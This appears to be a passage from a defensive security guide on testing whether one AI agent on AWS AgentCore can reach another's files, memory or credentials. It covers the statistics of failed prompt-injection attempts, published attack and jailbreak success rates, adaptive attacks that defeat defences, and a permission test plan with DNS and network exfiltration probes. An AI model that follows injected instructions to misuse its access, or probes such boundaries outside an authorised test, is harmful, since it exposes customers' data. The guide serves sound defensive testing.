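There are two ways to test whether the support agent can reach the billing files. In an assumed-compromise test, the tester has the agent's permissions and checks what they allow, regardless of how the model would behave. In a prompt-injection test, the tester sends the agent hostile instructions and checks whether the model follows them.

The assumed-compromise test suits a boundary claim because the claim has to hold even when an attacker controls the agent. Assuming compromise is also realistic, since any code on the agent's machine can obtain the role's credentials. AWS normally gives the same result for the same request unless the policies or circumstances change, so a tester who is refused once does not need to repeat the request.

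It is better to test the role's permissions from inside an agent's session, using the permission that lets a caller run shell commands there. That permission is dangerous in production but convenient here, because the requests come from the agent's own machine under its own role. A well-made trust policy lets only AgentCore assume the role, so testing from outside would mean adding another identity to the policy, which changes the thing under test, and sending the requests from a different network. AWS records who made each call in the audit log and the text of the command in the agent's log, and the tester can match the two by their shared request number.

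Prompt-injection tests measure how likely a stranger is to get the agent to misuse the permissions it has. They are particularly useful for harm that no permission can prevent, such as looking up another customer's order. An injection that brings back a billing file also disproves the boundary claim. A failed injection doesn't confirm it, because the model may have refused before AWS received any request, and the agent may still be able to reach the files.

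### What 300 failed attacks can show

Suppose a tester sends the support agent 300 hostile messages and none succeeds. If each message has the same probability p of working, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The largest p that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound on the success rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The true success rate could therefore still be about 1% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. After n failures, the upper bound on the success rate is approximately 3/n.

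| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on success per attempt | Chance that 100 attempts at that rate include a success |
|---|---|---|
| 129 | 2.3% | 90% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 5,841 | 0.05% | 5% |

To be 95% confident that an attacker's chance of success is below 5%, a tester needs about 58 failed attempts for every attempt the attacker might make. If the attacker can send a thousand messages, the tester needs more than 58,000 failed attempts.

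The top row is a real case. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 5 model in 129 browser scenarios. This is an excellent result, and the true rate may be far below 2.3%, but 129 scenarios are too few to establish that. A rate near 1% is also plausible. Anthropic measured 1.4% for its older Opus 4.5 in a browser with safeguards on, against an attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment.

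Real attempts aren't independent, and the calculation can be wrong in either direction. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that one set of strong attacks worked 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%. Probably the attacks almost never worked on some tasks and worked quickly on others. Similarly, 300 variations on one message count for much less than 300 independent trials, because a model that resists one of them will probably resist the rest.

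Attack success rates also don't transfer well between settings, so a company can't take the rate for its support agent from a model's published results. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attacks on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. With safeguards, the rate for 200 attempts was 57.1%.

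### Attackers who adapt to the defence

The calculation also holds only if the attacker sends the same kinds of message as the tester. A real attacker can study the agent's replies and revise the next message. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences this way in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the revised attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two defences that relied on the wording of the prompt, the success rate rose from as little as 1% with fixed attacks to over 95%.

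Those were mostly research defences, and models have improved since. But *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found the same gap in newer tests on a small open model. Defences that did well against fixed attacks failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive ones. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three of Anthropic's recent models with 7,826 harmful requests. The models resisted most attacks and stopped nearly all the fixed disguises, so most of the successful attacks were ones that revised themselves. That study covers jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden answers. A public support agent has to expect those too.

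The strongest models now do so well on standard tests that the tests are no longer informative. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used evaluations, so OpenAI trained another model to attack those models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection evaluation in the card. But *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. A company should still choose a model that resists injection, because it will then have to rely on the boundary less often.

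*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compares defences inside and outside the model. An automated attacker made more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations, revising its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each reply for secrets before the user saw it, let none through in 15,000 attacks.

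The filter probably held because its code treats every reply the same way, however persuasive the attacker has been. It is a good safeguard for a chat window, but it would do nothing against someone who takes the role's credentials and sends requests to AWS directly, as Zenity's researchers did. The company therefore still has to test the role's permissions.

### A test plan for the example account

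The plan below assumes the company has given the support agent the scoped role and switched on the relevant data events. Each attempt uses invented marker data. "Support role" means the support agent's execution role, used from inside the agent's own machine.

| Boundary claim | Identity used | Attempted action | Expected result | Expected record and alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The support agent cannot read billing files | Support role | Read a marker file in the billing bucket | Access denied | Storage data event; alert on any role except the finance agent's and its interpreter's |
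| It cannot read the finance agent's memory | Support role | List the store's events and retrieve its records | Access denied each time | Memory data event; alert on any role except the finance agent's |
| It cannot write to that memory | Support role | Add a marker entry | Access denied; store unchanged | Same as for reading |
| It cannot invoke the finance agent | Support role | Send a marker message | Access denied; no reply | Runtime data event; alert on any caller except the finance application |
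| It cannot use the finance agent's interpreter | Support role | Start a session | Access denied | Interpreter data event; alert on any role except the finance agent's |
| It cannot download the finance agent's image | Support role | Request the image from its repository | Access denied | Management event; alert when a role fetches another agent's image |
| It cannot get the finance agent's keys | Support role | Request a dummy key from Secrets Manager and another from AgentCore's credential store | Access denied both times | Management event for Secrets Manager, data event for the credential store; alert on the first attempt |
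| The metadata service gives no credentials to a plain request | Code in each agent's and interpreter's machine | Ask for credentials without a session token | Refused | None in the audit log; alert only if the machine's own logs cover it |
| The finance interpreter cannot send data out through DNS | Code in the interpreter | Look up a marker name in a domain the company owns | Lookup fails; nothing reaches the company's name server | DNS log, if switched on; alert on blocked names |
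| It cannot connect to outside servers | Code in the interpreter | Connect to a server the company runs elsewhere | Connection fails | Network flow log, if switched on; alert on rejected traffic |
| It cannot write to outside storage | Interpreter's role | Save a marker file in a bucket the company owns in another organisation | Access denied | Possibly none; note what appears |

The tester should use the finance agent's real identifiers, because a request for a store that doesn't exist will fail whatever the role allows, and an attacker may know the right identifier. The exact error also matters, because "access denied" is evidence for the claim, but "not found", "expired credentials" and a timeout are not. Gebala found that old versions of AWS's command-line program don't recognise AgentCore commands, so a careless script could count those failures as refusals.

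The invocation test fails if the finance agent replies at all, even to refuse, because a refusal from the model means AWS had already let the request through. The image test is the most likely to fail in a carefully run account, because AWS's sample role can fetch images from every repository.

Passing the metadata test shows protection only against careless link-fetching tools, not against an attacker who runs code. The tester should also make the normal request, with a session token, and check which role's credentials it returns. If the support agent's machine returns credentials for a role nobody expected, the company has been testing the wrong permissions.

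Claims with conditions need their own tests. If the support agent may pass a case number to the finance agent, the tester sends a harmless sentence instead of the number and expects the company's code to reject it. To test the claim that one customer's session can't read another customer's records, the tester creates two fictional customers, opens a session for one and asks for the other's order in that session.

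A test can also pass when one layer of protection is missing. Suppose the company relies on both a narrow role and an explicit deny on the billing bucket. The read fails if either is in place, so the test would pass even if somebody had forgotten the deny. To check the deny separately, the tester temporarily gives the support role permission to read the bucket and confirms that AWS still refuses the read.

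### Proving that the test can fail

If every attempt to cross a boundary is refused, the boundary may be holding or the test may be broken. Each test therefore needs a positive control, a run where the path is open and the test should detect it. *RAISED* (2026), a study of a defence against prompt injection, describes an automated attack on the researchers' own model that failed. The attacker never received any signal that would help it improve, so the researchers did not count its failure as evidence that the defence worked.

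In the test account, the tester can replace the support agent's scoped memory statement with the wildcard one, repeat the request and expect to see the marker. The tester then restores the scoped statement and expects a refusal. Only the permission changes, so it must be the cause of the different result. AWS can take time to apply a policy change, so the tester should wait and repeat the request before drawing a conclusion.

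Gebala followed this pattern by probing before and after adding the DNS firewall. Without the earlier probes, the failed lookup could have been another case of a broken network.

If an organisation-wide deny blocks even the wildcard role, the tester can use the finance agent's own role as the control, since that role is supposed to read the finance agent's memory. A successful read confirms that the store, the identifier and the request are correct, but not that the support agent's machine can send the request.

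Mitigant's emulation could serve as a positive control for the company's monitoring. It carries out a complete attack that should succeed, so if no alert goes off, the alerts aren't working. The company should test its alerts with both successful and refused attempts to cross the boundary, because an alert triggered only by refusals would miss an attacker whose requests AWS allows.

### Marker data and a separate test account

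Markers should be invented and harmless, such as an invoice for a customer that doesn't exist. Each store should have its own unique marker, so that a tester who finds one in the wrong place knows where it came from. The company can also search the agents' replies, logs and memories for markers afterwards, which might reveal a connection missing from the graph of who can act through whom.

The marker for the memory-writing test should be a plain label, never an instruction, because the finance agent will read it in later sessions if the boundary is open.

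These tests should run in a separate account that matches production. The company should build both accounts from the same templates, with the same roles, resource policies, network modes and software versions, and put the test account under the same organisation-wide policies. A test account with stricter limits would block attempts that production would allow. The tests should use dummy versions of outside services such as Slack.

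Before starting, the tester should try to connect from the test account to a server the company owns, to check for the mistake that left Anthropic's test machines online.

Templates don't include roles that people created by hand, so the company also has to compare the templates with what is in production. Even a list of what is in production can have gaps. Gebala found that AWS's request for listing code interpreters returns only the ones customers created, not AWS's ready-made one, which appears in the web console.

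A few tests are worth running in production as well, because the old roles are there. The tester can try to read a marker record, but should request only that record and shouldn't try to write anything. If the boundary is open, the test then exposes one invented invoice instead of thousands of real ones.

During cleanup, the tester should first undo any permission changes that widened access, since a forgotten wildcard statement would leave the account vulnerable. They should then remove their own right to run commands in agents' sessions, and then the markers. Torkura explains that AgentCore turns new memory events into longer-lasting records, so the tester should look for the marker in both the events and the records. The tester may have to wait before deleting a private network, because in Gebala's test AWS's network interfaces stayed attached for more than fifteen minutes after the interpreter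 was gone. A script that deletes the network immediately will fail and may leave resources behind.

### AWS's rules for testing

AWS says that customers don't need approval to run penetration tests on resources in their own accounts, but they may not test AWS's services themselves. AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* limits this permission to "listed services". An older answer on AWS re:Post, AWS's question-and-answer site, reproduces the list, which then had eight entries and included no agent service. AWS refuses all customer penetration tests of Connect Customer, its contact-centre service, because of the risk of damage, and notes that the service isn't on the list.

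The company should therefore look for AgentCore on the current list and ask AWS if it isn't there. Most of the plan is ordinary requests under the company's own roles, which AWS is unlikely to object to. The network probes are closer to a typical penetration test. For a larger exercise, in which one team attacks and another defends, AWS asks for a request form at least 14 business days in advance.

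AWS's legal protection for researchers excludes attacks on other customers, including guessing identifiers by brute force and flooding services with requests. The plan doesn't need brute force or flooding. If the company hires an outside tester, it can give permission to test only its own accounts.

If the support agent crosses the boundary because its role is too broad, the company has to fix the role itself, since AWS doesn't regard an action as a vulnerability if the customer's own configuration correctly authorised it. If the agent crosses even though every policy forbids it, the flaw may be in AWS's service, and the tester should stop and report it to AWS immediately.

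AWS also offers an automated tester. According to AWS's *Enable penetration test*, it looks for vulnerabilities in web applications and APIs on domains the customer has verified. It may find a flaw in the website in front of the support agent, but that description doesn't include testing whether one agent's role can read another's memory.

### When to repeat the tests

A passed test applies only to the account as it was on the day of the test. The company should repeat the test plan whenever somebody adds an agent, a tool or a role, or changes a policy or a network. A new agent needs tests in both directions with every existing agent. An attack that takes less than a minute can run before each deployment, so there is little reason to save the tests for an annual review.

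A new model is a reason to repeat the prompt-injection tests but not the permission tests, because AWS's decision to allow or deny a request doesn't depend on the model. A newer model can be worse in some respects. Opus 5.5 did well against injection in Anthropic's evaluations, but in the same evaluations, when it worked as an agent without the usual production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than the other models tested.

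The provider can also change a role's permissions without any action by the customer. AWS says that updating one of its ready-made policies affects every role that uses it, and that updates are most likely when a service gains new features. A role that passed in March could therefore have new permissions in June. By contrast, roles that the starter toolkit generated normally keep their old permissions until the company corrects them.

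AWS also keeps adding AgentCore features that affect who can act for whom. AWS says one of them lets an agent get access to protected resources on behalf of a signed-in user without asking for consent each time. A company that adopts this feature should add tests for what the agent can reach with a user's access.

A customer may not hear about a change when it happens. Zenity's researchers only learned that AWS had narrowed the toolkit's role when they checked again. Running the plan weekly would catch most such changes within days, though the weekly interval is a judgement about cost and risk that the evidence doesn't specifically support.

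### Criteria for release and for stopping

The company should decide what each result means before running the tests, when nobody is under pressure to launch.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| AWS refused every crossing, every positive control worked, and the expected records and alerts appeared | Release |
| Any crossing succeeded | Stop, close the path and run the whole plan again |
| A positive control failed, or a test ended in a timeout or an unexplained error | Stop; treat the claim as untested |
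| AWS refused the crossing, but no record or alert appeared | Hold agents that can reach sensitive data; allow others with a date for fixing the logs |
| A marker turned up somewhere unexpected | Stop until somebody has found the connection |

Testers have to rerun the whole plan after a fix because closing one path can leave another open. For example, a developer might remove only some of a role's wildcards.

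A good score on prompt-injection tests shouldn't outweigh a successful crossing. It should count in a separate decision about the harm an agent could do within its permitted access. The support agent needs to look up orders, so the company has to decide how often it can tolerate a stranger tricking the agent into showing another customer's order, and whether to restrict each session to one customer instead. If the model is the only protection, a named manager should accept or refuse that product risk.

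If a test fails on an agent that is already running, the company should immediately add an explicit deny, which works even before anyone finds the policy that opened the path. It should then search the logs for earlier use. If data events were off, an empty search result doesn't show that the path was never used. The company should also replace any keys the agent could have read and check the other agents' memories for entries nobody can explain.
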